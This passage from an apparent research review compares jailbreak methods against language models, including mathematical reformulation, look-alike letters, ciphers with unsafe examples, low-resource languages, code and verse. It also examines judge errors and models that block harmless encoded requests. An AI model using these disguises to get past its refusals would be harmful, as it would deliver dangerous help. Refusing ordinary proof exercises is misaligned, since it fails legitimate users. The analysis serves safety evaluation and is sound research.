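On InternVL3, camouflage without symbols produced about two thirds of the increase that formal logic did. On Qwen3-VL, it raised the share of requests answered from almost zero to nearly half. Pixtral already answered 45% of plain requests, so any encoding had less room to raise the rate. This is some of the best available evidence that rewriting can work without notation, although the camouflage and the logic problems differ in many other ways, and the comparison was incidental to the study's purpose.

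Zhou and colleagues found no such effect from gentler rewording. Averaged over their five models, the rate of harmful help was 12.4% for the original requests, 11.1% for paraphrases and 7.9% for versions that a language model had recast as indirect or hypothetical questions. Part of the drop for the indirect versions reflects lost meaning, because their judge found that only 82.4% of them kept the original intent. Even so, having a model rewrite a request is clearly not enough to raise that rate. Something about turning the request into a problem to solve, or disguising its subject, seems to be necessary.

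### An experiment that would isolate the cause

A clean test would vary notation and reformulation independently. It needs four versions of each request, which a harmless sentence can again illustrate:

| | Ordinary English | Formal notation |
|---|---|---|
| Original statement | A: Every guest is greeted. | B: ∀x (Guest(x) → Greeted(x)) |
| Reformulated problem | C: Consider the guests and the people who are greeted. Show that the first group lies inside the second. | D: Let G be the set of guests and W the set of people who are greeted. Show that G ⊆ W. |

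If A, B, C and D also stand for the success rates of the four versions, the average effect of each change is

notation effect = ½ [(B − A) + (D − C)]

reformulation effect = ½ [(C − A) + (D − B)]

and the interaction, which shows whether notation matters more once the request has become a problem, is

(D − C) − (B − A)

If the rates were 5%, 10%, 50% and 55%, notation would add 5 points and reformulation 45, with no interaction, as the researchers' conclusion predicts. If they were instead 5%, 10%, 10% and 55%, each change alone would add only 5 points, and the interaction would add another 40. The published results can't distinguish these cases because they don't include version C.

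The researchers should test each of the four versions with and without the same template. To control for length, they could pad version A with an unrelated, harmless exercise until it is as long as version D. They should also use the same key terms in all four versions, because otherwise version D might succeed only because the helper chose blander words.

Zhou and colleagues set a good example for the rest. They prepared every version in advance and sent identical text to all the models, so no model being tested had to do the rewriting. They checked whether each version kept its intent, and they measured how much results vary when the same request is repeated. When they ran 370 plain requests five times at temperature 0 on two models, no safe outcome became harmful, though the wording of the answers often changed.

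Symbolic prompts are probably noisier. When Zhang and colleagues reran formal-logic problems on five commercial models under the same conditions, between 3 and 15 of every 100 verdicts flipped, and the overall rates moved by up to 7 points. The original comparison reported that its settings left no random variation, which now looks too optimistic. The noise is far too small to explain a 45-point gap, but it matters for notation effects of only a few points.

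Detecting such an effect would also take more requests. With 159 independent requests per version and rates near 50%, the margin of error on a difference is about 11 points. Reducing it to 5 points would take roughly 770 requests per version, though fewer would be needed if every model received all four versions of the same requests. A good test would also include matched harmless requests and a judge that can tell harmful help from mere non-refusal. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues for both, based on experiments with altered letters that included a template-only control.

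### Vicuna and the problem of low scores

Vicuna 13B is an older open model fine-tuned on user conversations without explicit safety training. It gave harmful answers to 22.0% of plain HarmBench requests, the highest rate of the eight models. Its rates for set theory and logic problems were 44.7% and 40.9%, well below those of the other models from before GPT-5. Quantum problems succeeded 21.4% of the time, no more often than plain requests. If refusals were the only obstacle, Vicuna should have been among the easiest models to jailbreak with mathematics.

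The researchers attribute this to weak mathematical reasoning, which is the most natural explanation. A model that can't follow a problem may write something irrelevant, and a judge with only two labels has to count that as a refusal. The pattern matches what Peng and colleagues saw when small models were given logical formulas in Chinese. But the researchers don't report how often Vicuna refused and how often it gave an irrelevant answer, so their explanation remains an inference.

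The same explanation is much less convincing for GPT-5, which the researchers also mention in connection with the quantum problems. GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 13.2% of these problems, compared with 50.3% for GPT-4o mini, and the older, smaller model is unlikely to have understood quantum notation better. GPT-5 more likely recognized the request, or solved the physics without supplying anything harmful.

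### Differences between model generations

GPT-5 resisted all three reformulations, including set theory, better than GPT-4o mini did. On HarmBench, attack success rates ranged from 50% to 60% on GPT-4o mini but only from 13% to 32% on GPT-5. GPT-5 did worse on JailbreakBench, with rates of 25% to 52%. GPT-5 mini resisted about as well as GPT-5 on HarmBench, with rates of 15% to 31%, and the study implies that it had no input filter. If so, GPT-5's input filter can't fully explain its greater resistance.

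Google's models show no comparable improvement. Averaged over the three reformulations, the success rate on HarmBench was 58.9% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 61.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. On JailbreakBench the rates were 69.7% and 66.7%. Gemini 3 Flash also answered more of the plain harmful requests on HarmBench, 16.4% compared with 4.4% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

The filter study adds two models to this comparison. Its formal-logic problems came from the same helper model, and GPT-5 nano originally judged the answers, so the HarmBench rates are roughly comparable despite the smaller sample of 100 requests.

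| Developer | Earlier model | Later models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini: 58.5% | GPT-5 mini: 31.4%; GPT-5: 32.1% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 61.6% | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 55%; Gemini 3 Flash: 58.5% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 57.2% | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 56% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 therefore did no better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on logic problems. This is surprising given the 6% that Atil and colleagues measured for LogiBreak on Claude Sonnet 4, an earlier model in the same series. The two results used different models, templates and requests, but they suggest that a Claude model can recognize a harmful sentence written in logic and still miss the same kind of request when it is rewritten as a proof exercise.

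Set-theory prompts, by contrast, succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 25% of the time, less than half the 56.6% rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The newer model's responses were scored by a stricter judge, GPT-5 mini, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since the change of judge lowered Claude's rate on the logic problems only from 56% to 52%. Anthropic may have trained the newer model on the set-theory method, which had been public since 2024, but there is no direct evidence of that. A filter in front of the model may also have blocked some prompts.

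The May study suggests a different reason why logic might outlast set theory, namely that a chain of proof steps hides intent better than membership of a set does. On the two GPT-5 models, logic succeeded 42.1% of the time over both sets of requests, compared with 37.1% for set theory. That advantage comes almost entirely from GPT-5 mini. On GPT-5 itself, logic was about four points ahead on HarmBench and about four behind on JailbreakBench. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, set theory did better, succeeding 58% of the time under the stricter judge, compared with 41% for logic. Which formalism works better evidently depends on the model, so testing a model on only one of them can be misleading about how well its refusals extend to mathematics.

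## What success rates and refusal rates leave out

Every comparison so far depends on a judge's labels, and scores built from those labels can mislead. The judge may count any response that isn't a refusal as a success, or it may count harmless or useless text as a success. Both errors make jailbreaks look more effective than they are, and researchers have been building stricter judges since 2024. A high refusal rate may also come from a model that refuses everything in a certain format, which makes the model look safer than it is. The only way to detect this is to send harmless requests in the same format, which studies of mathematical prompts have not done.

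### Responses that are neither refusals nor help

Early jailbreak studies often checked only whether a response began with a stock refusal phrase. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024) argued that this and similar practices had produced many exaggerated claims of near-100% success. They found that existing judges significantly overstated how well jailbreaks worked, compared with human judgments. One reason is that jailbreaks that get past refusal training also tend to make a model less capable, so it may comply but write nothing useful.

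Their own judge, StrongREJECT, gives every refusal a score of zero. It rates any other response for how specific and how convincing it is. With both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A willing but vague response scores well below 1, whereas a check for refusal phrases would count it as a complete success.

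Several newer judges have followed. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six judges with human labels on two datasets. One dataset contains 330 responses from GPT-4o mini to eight kinds of jailbreak, with all refusals removed beforehand. Human labelers counted only 73 of these responses (22%) as successful jailbreaks, whereas a check for refusal phrases would have put the success rate close to 100%.

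The most accurate judge on both datasets was JADES, which splits a harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores how well the response answers each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of a mixed set of 400 responses and 95.2% of the 330 non-refusals. StrongREJECT came second, with 89.5% and 93.0%. JailbreakBench's judge, which gives a single overall verdict, agreed on 85.5% of the non-refusals. Mu's figures imply that it marked about 85 responses as successful, 30 of them wrongly, and missed about 18 real successes. Because these errors partly cancelled out, its overall success rate was only four points too high. A success rate can therefore be nearly right even when many individual labels are wrong, which matters more when researchers compare topics or individual requests.

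The JADES team also assembled the mixed dataset, though JADES did just as well on the other one. Neither dataset includes mathematical prompts.

### Judge errors on symbolic responses

The best check for responses to symbolic prompts comes from the research group behind the May 2026 comparison of encodings. In *Blind, Not Weak*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) labelled 100 responses by hand, including answers to set-theory, logic and code prompts. They then had GPT-5 mini judge the same responses under HarmBench's rules, adding that a response does not count as harmful if it merely repeats the request or has nothing to do with it.

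GPT-5 mini agreed with the human labels on 84 of the 100. Cohen's kappa, a relative of the agreement measure used for LogiBreak's translations, corrects this figure for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.68

Human raters judged 62 responses harmful, while GPT-5 mini flagged only 50. It missed 23% of the harmful responses and wrongly flagged 5% of the others, so it understated the success rate on this sample. The sample was hard because it included 30 responses that judges had disagreed about.

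These two error rates show what an imperfect judge does to a comparison. If a judge detects a share s of real successes and wrongly flags a share f of other responses, a true success rate t appears as

a = s·t + f·(1 − t)

With s = 0.77 and f = 0.05, a true rate of zero appears as 5% and a true rate of 50% appears as 41%. The measured difference between two kinds of prompt is s − f, or 0.72, times the true difference. Errors like these therefore cannot create a gap between plain and mathematical requests, but a measured rate of 5% on plain requests may consist entirely of mistakes.

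That reasoning holds only if the judge errs equally often on both kinds of prompt, and it may not. On responses to formal-logic prompts, κ was only 0.49, the lowest of any type. The disagreements there were over responses that restated the request in symbols without carrying it out. The estimate is rough because there were at most 33 responses of each type, but the difference between restating a request and carrying it out is the most important distinction for mathematical prompts.

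HarmBench's classifier did slightly worse, with a κ of 0.61, and it could process only 85 of the 100 responses because the rest were too long. In a larger collection from the same group, 23% of responses to set-theory prompts and 28% of responses to logic prompts exceeded its length limit. Bethany and colleagues used this classifier for MathPrompt. If the models of 2024 wrote answers that long, the classifier may not have processed all of them.

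### The harm gap

Blanket refusal can be detected only from how a model responds to harmless requests, so better judging of harmful answers cannot reveal it. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, posted in September 2026, Zhang and colleagues examined how four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters respond to such requests: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Tülu-3-8B.

Each model received JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests and the 100 harmless ones that match them by topic, each in three conditions. The plain condition used the request alone. The template-only condition put the unchanged request inside a template that described it as encoded. The encoded condition used the same template but replaced some of the request's Latin letters with look-alike Cyrillic ones. A person would notice little difference, but the model receives different characters. GPT-5 mini then decided whether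 each response was a refusal.

The harm gap is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the refusal rate on matched harmless ones. It is 1 for a model that refuses every harmful request and no harmless one, and 0 for a model whose refusals don't depend on whether a request is harmful, such as one that refuses everything or nothing. The table gives refusal rates as percentages and the gap as a fraction.

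| Model | Plain, harmful | Plain, harmless | Gap | Look-alike, harmful | Look-alike, harmless | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92 | 10 | +0.82 | 99 | 99 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92 | 11 | +0.81 | 91 | 30 | +0.61 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95 | 16 | +0.79 | 93 | 48 | +0.45 |
| Mistral-7B | 38 | 1 | +0.37 | 91 | 63 | +0.28 |

In plain text, Llama refused 92% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, a difference of +0.82. With look-alike letters it refused 99% of both, a difference of 0.00, so it no longer distinguished between them at all. Qwen still did so fairly well. But an ordinary jailbreak benchmark sends only harmful requests, so it would rank Llama first of the four models and Qwen tied with Mistral for last.

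Mistral refused most requests written in look-alike letters, including 63% of the harmless ones. It had refused only 38% of the harmful requests in plain text, so on harmful requests alone the encoding would seem to have made it far safer. Across the four models, the encoding narrowed the range of refusal rates on harmful requests from 57 points to 8, but widened the range on harmless requests from 15 points to 69.

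With 100 requests of each kind, a gap between refusal rates p and q has a margin of error of about

1.96 × √( p(1 − p)/100 + q(1 − q)/100 )

which for Qwen's encoded gap is 0.11. The loss of harm gap is larger than chance would explain for Llama, Tülu and Qwen. Mistral's loss of 0.09 is not.

A model might refuse harmless encoded requests more often because it reads them less well. Zhang and colleagues tested for this by asking the models to decode the text. All four decoded most of it, and three decoded the harmful and harmless requests about equally well. The fourth, Tülu, decoded 88% of the harmful requests and 78% of the harmless ones, a difference too small to explain its results.

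The judge was also instructed to label a response a "refusal" if it only repeats the request or has nothing to do with it. Two models from other developers relabelled a sample of responses, and by their estimates 49% or 63% of the refusals were repetitions or irrelevant answers. Leaving out the repetitions hardly changes the harm gaps for look-alike letters, but that check does not remove the irrelevant answers. The 99% refusal rate for Llama therefore means that it gave a relevant answer to about one request in a hundred, and it may have misunderstood some of the other requests rather than declined them.

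### Template or characters

The template-only condition separates two things that the encoded condition changes together. The total loss of harm gap is the sum of a template effect and a character effect:

gap(plain) − gap(encoded) = [gap(plain) − gap(template only)] + [gap(template only) − gap(encoded)]

These figures come from a separate run, so they differ slightly from those above.

| Model | Gap, plain | Gap, template only | Gap, look-alike letters | Lost to template | Lost to characters |
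|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.83 | +0.16 | −0.01 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Tülu-3-8B | +0.80 | +0.52 | +0.43 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.82 | +0.80 | +0.55 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.36 | +0.48 | +0.27 | −0.12 | 0.21 |

Most of Llama's loss came from a template that described requests as encoded, rather than from unusual characters. The model refused 83% of harmless requests in ordinary English when they appeared in the template, compared with 10% when they stood alone. Tülu, built on a Llama base model, shows a weaker version of the same pattern. The template had almost no effect on Qwen, whose loss came from the characters. Mistral's gap grew slightly under the template, though the change may be due to chance. Comparing only plain and encoded requests would have made the characters look responsible for every model's loss.

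Llama's reaction may come partly from the oddity of the condition. The template falsely describes plain English as encoded, and the judge might well count a reply that pointed this out as a refusal, because its definition of refusal is broad. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often that happened.

LogiBreak's template-only control covered only harmful requests, so it could not show whether the template made models refuse harmless ones.

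### Across a whole training pipeline

The four models differ in too many ways to show how training affects the harm gap. Tülu allows a better comparison because its developers started from one base model and released a version after each stage of post-training. The stages are supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

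| | After fine-tuning | After preference optimization | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, harmful refused | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| Plain, harmless refused | 45% | 17% | 16% |
| Harm gap, plain | +0.55 | +0.79 | +0.80 |
| Look-alike, harmful refused | 99% | 90% | 94% |
| Look-alike, harmless refused | 79% | 61% | 48% |
| Harm gap, look-alike | +0.20 | +0.29 | +0.46 |
| Difference between the gaps | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

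From the first version to the last, the encoded gap rose by 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.38) and the plain gap rose by 0.25, so training helped in both conditions but left the difference between them almost unchanged. Preference optimization produced nearly all of the improvement on plain requests, while most of the improvement on encoded requests came with reinforcement learning. The study doesn't explain why.

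The model's refusal rate on harmful encoded requests fell from 99% to 94%, a difference of five requests that could be due to chance. A standard benchmark based on these requests alone would have shown no change or a slight decline, even though the model was becoming much better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

The plain condition mattered as much as the harmless requests. In an early analysis without it, Zhang and colleagues saw refusals of harmless encoded requests fall at every stage and concluded that training was gradually restoring the harm gap. They then added plain requests and found that refusals of those had also fallen, from 45% to 16%. They withdrew the conclusion because the model had mostly become less likely to refuse requests of any kind.

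These results all come from one published recipe and one encoding. The researchers also chose their thresholds using the same 200 requests they report results for, so the exact figures may not carry over to other requests.

### Mathematical bold letters

Only two of the seven encodings in the September study were readable and gave stable harm gaps on more than one model. The second of these is a surface encoding that makes text look mathematical without adding any mathematics. It uses the bold letters that Unicode, the standard list of computer characters, provides for mathematical formulas, as in "𝐄𝐯𝐞𝐫𝐲 𝐠𝐮𝐞𝐬𝐭 𝐢𝐬 𝐠𝐫𝐞𝐞𝐭𝐞𝐝."

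| Model | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Harm gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59% | 41% | +0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86% | 9% | +0.77 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 44% | 6% | +0.38 |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 100% | not defined |

Mistral could not decode any of this text, so a test with only harmful requests would give it a perfect safety score.

Llama's harm gap was small with both bold and look-alike letters, but for different reasons. Bold letters made it refuse fewer harmful requests and more harmless ones, while look-alike letters made it refuse nearly everything. We therefore can't generalize about how encodings affect the harm gap, even for a single model.

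Tülu's result complicates the earlier finding that symbols alone do little. It refused 95% of plain harmful requests but only 44% of those in bold letters. A template probably isn't the cause, since Tülu refused 98% of harmful requests written in ordinary letters inside the look-alike template. So changing the characters may be enough to make some small models refuse much less often. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how many of the non-refusals gave harmful help, so these figures don't show how often jailbreaks succeeded.

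### The judge that flagged harmless answers

The study reports no attack success rates because its binary jailbreak judge, which labels each response a success or a failure, did badly in a simple test. The judge marked 61% to 70% of responses to plain harmless requests as successful jailbreaks. On harmful requests, the success rate it gave was within one percentage point of the share of responses that were not refusals.

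Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge merely detects non-refusals. That is roughly right, but the models refused at most 16% of the harmless requests, so a pure detector of non-refusals would have flagged at least 84%, and the judge flagged 61% to 70%. The test also differs from the judge's normal job because the requests are harmless, and a judge that mainly checks whether a response does what was asked will flag a good answer to a harmless question. The study does not print the judge's prompt, so it isn't clear how much of the 61% to 70% came from this. The figure shows that the judge failed to check reliably for harm, but it is not the judge's error rate on harmful requests.

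The group's May study, *Exposing LLM Safety Gaps Through Mathematical Encoding*, used GPT-5 nano as its judge, with HarmBench's rules, while the September study ran its judges on GPT-5 mini. Zhang and colleagues write that no attack success rate they had measured previously is fit to report, but they don't specify whether they mean the May results.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the May judge did more than count non-refusals. Vicuna 13B scored only 15% on JailbreakBench requests in quantum notation. Many of its answers were probably irrelevant, and GPT-5 nano correctly scored them as failures. If every non-refusal had counted as a success, Vicuna would have had to refuse the other 85% of requests, which is unlikely for a model without explicit safety training.

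GPT-5 nano is still the weaker judge. Its κ in the hand-labelled sample was 0.62, compared with 0.68 for GPT-5 mini. Over a larger set of identical responses, the average success rate was 20.8% with GPT-5 nano as judge and 16.4% with GPT-5 mini. But GPT-5 mini undercounted harmful responses in the hand-labelled sample, so GPT-5 nano's higher rate isn't necessarily less accurate. The May rates could be somewhat too high or too low. Judging errors could produce the 45-point difference between reformulations and surface encodings only if they differed greatly between the two kinds of response, and nobody has tested GPT-5 nano for that with human labels.

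### Mathematical prompts without a harmless comparison

Zhang and colleagues checked eleven papers on jailbreaks that transform a request, including LogiBreak and their own group's May study. Neither of those two tested its encoding on harmless requests. Only one of the eleven, a study of ciphers by Handa and colleagues (2025), reported a refusal rate for harmless encoded requests, and one model in that study wrongly flagged up to 40% of them. The survey did not cover MathPrompt, whose 120 questions were all harmful.

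How a model treats harmless problems in the same notation matters more when the success rate is low. If a model gives harmful help in response to a set-theory problem, that help is harmful however the model treats harmless problems, so the validity of the high rates on 2024 models depends on the judge's accuracy. Low rates are harder to interpret because the model may have recognized the harmful request, misunderstood the problem, or refused because of the format.

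Surface encodings almost never succeeded against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the model may have been rejecting the format rather than recognizing the harmful content. The template used for these encodings presented each request as a message to decode, and a similar template led Llama to refuse most harmless plain-English requests. The same doubt applies to GPT-5's lower rates on reformulated problems. The evidence that Claude Sonnet 4 recognized the harmful content is stronger, because it explained the danger in LogiBreak's formulas.

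A safety filter's block rate on harmful requests can be misleading without its block rate on harmless ones. In tests from *Blind, Not Weak*, the filter Llama Guard 3 blocked 94% of harmful requests both in plain text and inside a program, but the share of harmless requests it blocked rose from 10% in plain text to 61% inside the program. The filter was worse at telling the two apart inside the program, which the 94% alone would not show. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang and colleagues gave two text-only filters requests as pictures. Each filter blocked none of 100 harmful requests and none of 200 harmless ones, because no text from the pictures reached it. The harmful results alone would have wrongly suggested that the filters failed because they were bad at recognizing harm.

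One could defend blanket refusal of look-alike letters on the grounds that few people have an honest reason to send them, though Zhang and colleagues take no position on that. Blanket refusal of set theory and logic would be much harder to defend, because students and researchers type both into chat assistants every day. A model that became safe against mathematical prompts by refusing proof exercises would fail many of its ordinary users, but its score would improve on a benchmark made only of harmful requests.

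The missing comparison would be easy to run. JailbreakBench already has 100 matched harmless requests, and the helper model that reformulated the harmful ones could reformulate these with the same instructions and put them in the same template. If GPT-5 refused many of the harmless problems too, its advantage over GPT-4o mini would come partly from a tendency to refuse the format itself. If it answered nearly all of them, it would probably have learned to recognize harmful requests in mathematical form.

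## Comparisons with ciphers, code, unfamiliar scripts and verse

Mathematics seems to be one of several unusual ways of writing a request that can get past a model's refusals. Before the first set-theory study appeared in September 2024, researchers had already obtained harmful answers from GPT-4 with ciphers, rare languages and program code. In 2025 another group obtained them from many newer models with verse, although some recent models resist verse much better than they resist set theory.

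### Ciphers

In *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023) tested two OpenAI models from June 2023, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. They used 199 requests on each of 11 topics from a Chinese safety benchmark, in the original Chinese and in English translation. Their prompt template explained the cipher and included three example exchanges with unsafe answers. GPT-4 also judged the responses, and its judgments on crime matched human labels 96.3% of the time.

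The table gives their English results for crime, in per cent. "Readable" is the share of 50 responses that people found natural and relevant to the request, and it includes refusals.

| Form of the request | Readable, GPT-3.5 | Readable, GPT-4 | Unsafe, GPT-3.5 | Unsafe, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain English with unsafe examples | 100 | 100 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
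| Atbash (reversed alphabet) | 0 | 24 | – | – |
| Morse code | 0 | 86 | – | 55.3 |
| Caesar cipher (shifted alphabet) | 0 | 94 | – | 73.4 |
| ASCII (a number for each character) | 48 | 100 | 37.2 | 68.3 |
| Imaginary cipher | 100 | 96 | 38.2 | 70.9 |

The template in the last row mentioned a cipher, but the request, the examples and the answers were all in ordinary English. It worked about as well as the real ciphers, so much of the effect must have come from the template.

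The unsafe examples had the largest effect. When Yuan and colleagues removed them, GPT-4's unsafe rate fell from 70.9% to 3.0% for the imaginary cipher and from 68.3% to 6.5% for ASCII. With harmless examples in their place, the rate was 2.0% for ASCII, but still 25.6% for the Caesar cipher and 39.7% for Morse code. Those two ciphers apparently weakened refusals, but much less than the headline figures suggest.

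### Languages with little training text

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to translate the 520 AdvBench requests into 12 languages. They sent each translation, without a template, to the same June 2023 version of GPT-4 and translated the answers back. People then labelled each answer as harmful engagement, a refusal or unclear. Some of the results, in per cent, were as follows.

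| Language | Harmful | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96 | 99.04 | 0.00 |
| Italian | 0.58 | 99.23 | 0.19 |
| Thai | 10.38 | 85.96 | 3.66 |
| Zulu | 53.08 | 17.12 | 29.80 |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.08 | 45.19 | 11.73 |
| Hmong | 28.85 | 4.62 | 66.53 |
| Guarani | 15.96 | 18.27 | 65.77 |

The study's often-cited success rate of 79% is the share of requests that worked in at least one of the last four languages, which gives an attacker four tries at each request. The average success rate for a single language in that group is 35%.

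The 79% does tell us something about how the failures are distributed. If success in each language were independent of success in the others, the combined rate would be

1 − (1 − 0.531)(1 − 0.431)(1 − 0.289)(1 − 0.160) ≈ 84%

which is close to the measured rate. Switching languages evidently exposes different requests, whereas LogiBreak's repeated attempts mostly succeeded on the same ones.

Many of the unclear answers came from misunderstanding. GPT-4 sometimes identified the language and translated the request instead of answering it, and sometimes mistook a computer script for the script of a play.

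Later work confirmed the general gap. A 2024 study by Deng and colleagues found unsafe outputs about three times as often in languages with little training text as in well-resourced ones, according to a summary in *Minionese* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark. Results for newer models are mixed. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) concludes that translation alone no longer gets a request past the safeguards of the models it tested, which included GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Similarly, Atil and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 refused plain requests in Telugu about as reliably as in English.

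Translation still worked when combined with a longer conversation, with an overall harmful response rate of 59.5% in automated tests. Some of the apparent resistance also came from models misunderstanding bad machine translations. When humans translated the requests instead, success rates rose by 28.6% in isiXhosa and 30.6% in isiZulu.

Open models remain much weaker. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) gives the following compliance rates for Qwen2.5-14B, a model from 2024:

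| Language | Usual script | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| English | Latin | 4.9% |
| Belarusian | Cyrillic | 24.7% |
| Yoruba | Latin | 61.5% |
| Bashkir | Cyrillic | 87.9% |
| Tajik | Cyrillic | 92.0% |

An automated classifier produced these labels, and the highest figures may include many poor answers. Still, Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik all use Cyrillic letters and differ by up to 67 points, so an unfamiliar script can't be the main cause. The differences seem more likely to come from how much text there is in each language, or how close the language is to a well-covered one such as Russian.

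### Program code

*CodeAttack* (2024) turned requests into code-completion tasks and succeeded more than 80% of the time on every model tested, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and the Llama 2 series. As a rough baseline, GPT-4 answered about 1% of plain English requests in the test by Yong and colleagues, though the two studies used different procedures. *CodeAttack* also found that safety training carried over less well the further prompts departed from ordinary language.

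Newer models haven't closed this gap consistently. In the reruns by Fang and colleagues, code-based and similar methods still succeeded most of the time on GPT-5.1, though one of them almost never worked on GPT-OSS-120B.

The result on distance from ordinary language suggests a simple theory that refusals weaken as prompts look less like natural language. Verse is a good test of this theory because poems are written entirely in natural language.

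### Verse

In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) wrote 20 poems in English and Italian, each ending in an explicit instruction. They sent each poem once to 25 models from nine developers. The average attack success rate was 62%, which exactly matches the mean of the individual model rates they list. Those rates range from 0% for GPT-5 nano to 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

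The 62% figure is weak evidence about the effect of verse itself. With only twenty poems, a single poem changes a model's rate by five points. The researchers also selected the poems by hand and report no rates for the same requests in prose.

Their larger experiment does have a prose baseline. DeepSeek-R1 converted 1,200 prompts from an MLCommons safety benchmark into verse, and the average success rate rose from 8.08% in prose to 43.07% in verse. Averaging the per-model figures again gives both numbers to within rounding. The effect varied widely between developers.

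| Developer | Prose | Verse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% |
| Mistral AI | 21.9% | 70.7% |
| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% |
| Qwen | 6.3% | 62.2% |
| Moonshot AI | 6.1% | 52.2% |
| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% |
| xAI | 11.9% | 35.0% |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% |
| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% |

The word "universal" in the paper's title is too strong. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave fewer unsafe answers to verse (0.6%) than to prose (2.3%), and no OpenAI or Anthropic model exceeded 10% except the open model GPT-OSS-20B, at 23.3%.

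Three open models judged the responses by majority vote, and people checked a sample of 600. The criteria counted any willing engagement with a harmful request as unsafe, which is looser than requiring usable help. DeepSeek-R1 was the converter, one of the judges and one of the models tested. These choices are reasons for some caution about the exact rates, but they could not plausibly produce a 35-point average increase, because the same judges scored the responses to the prose prompts.

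Some of the same researchers then tried to find out which features of a poem matter, in *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026). They tested Qwen3-14B, whose rate of unsafe responses rose from 10.4% in prose to 46.9% in verse. They removed rhyme, metre, imagery and other devices from poems and added them to prose, using 30 pairs of prompts for each change. On average, adding or removing a single device changed the outcome in only about 16% of cases.

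Rhyme shows why such tests are hard to interpret. Adding it to prose turned 7 of 30 refusals into unsafe answers. But the researchers found that rhyming had forced them to replace blunt words with milder synonyms in those seven prompts, and they attributed the change to the vocabulary. In a further test, swapping explicit harmful terms between the prose and the poems changed the outcomes, while substituting moderately neutral terms did not.

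Sorokoletova and colleagues conclude that the effect needs both an irregular style and the avoidance of explicit harmful words. They also cite follow-up work from their laboratory in which folktales succeeded slightly more often than poems, so verse isn't essential. Their evidence is suggestive, since they tested only 30 pairs per device on a single model. The poems were also 3.3 times as long as the prose on average, and the researchers didn't control for length.

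The model seems to have distinguished the poems from prose. A simple classifier could tell verse from prose 98.5% of the time using the model's attention patterns, meaning how strongly each step of its computation draws on each earlier token. The same patterns predicted with only about 66% accuracy whether an answer would be unsafe.

### Is unusual form the common factor?

Poems, Zulu sentences and the imaginary cipher are all natural language, so these cases don't share an absence of natural language. Removing natural language also isn't enough to get past a model's refusals. Base64 leaves no readable words, yet GPT-4 gave harmful answers to only 0.19% of the Base64 requests in tests by Yong and colleagues, who suspect that OpenAI had already trained the model against that encoding.

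Unusual form is a better explanation, but an incomplete one. Sentences with mathematical symbols scattered through them are unusual, yet they succeeded hardly more often than plain ones. They keep every alarming word, whereas a translation into Zulu replaces all of them and a poem can replace the worst. This fits the conclusion about verse that a strange form and the absence of alarming words work together. Changing the vocabulary alone seems not to be enough, since ordinary paraphrases had no such effect in the experiments by Zhou and colleagues.

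The absence of warning words can't be the whole explanation, because LogiBreak's formulas kept most of the original vocabulary and still succeeded against most models.

The explanation is also circular if "unusual" just means "a form that models fail to refuse". A form should count as unusual if it is rare in the model's refusal training. Olmo's safety examples are public, so someone could rank forms by how often they appear there and check whether the ranking predicts the model's refusals.

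Even if unusual form is the common factor, models differ in which forms they are most vulnerable to. The next table compares the verse results with the set-theory and logic results for three models, in per cent.

| Model | Verse | Set theory | Formal logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.1 | 27.7 | 32.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 3.7 | 24.5 | 31.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.8 | 58 | 41–55 |

The two OpenAI models gave harmful answers to mathematical problems about four to eight times as often as to verse. The studies used different requests, converters and judges, which could explain part of the gap. But Gemini 2.5 Flash shows no such gap, so the verse experiment wasn't a milder test for every model. OpenAI may have trained its models more thoroughly on literary disguises, which are an older and better-known jailbreak. This is a guess, but it would explain why mathematics is more effective than verse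 on some models and not on others.

### The model has to be able to read it

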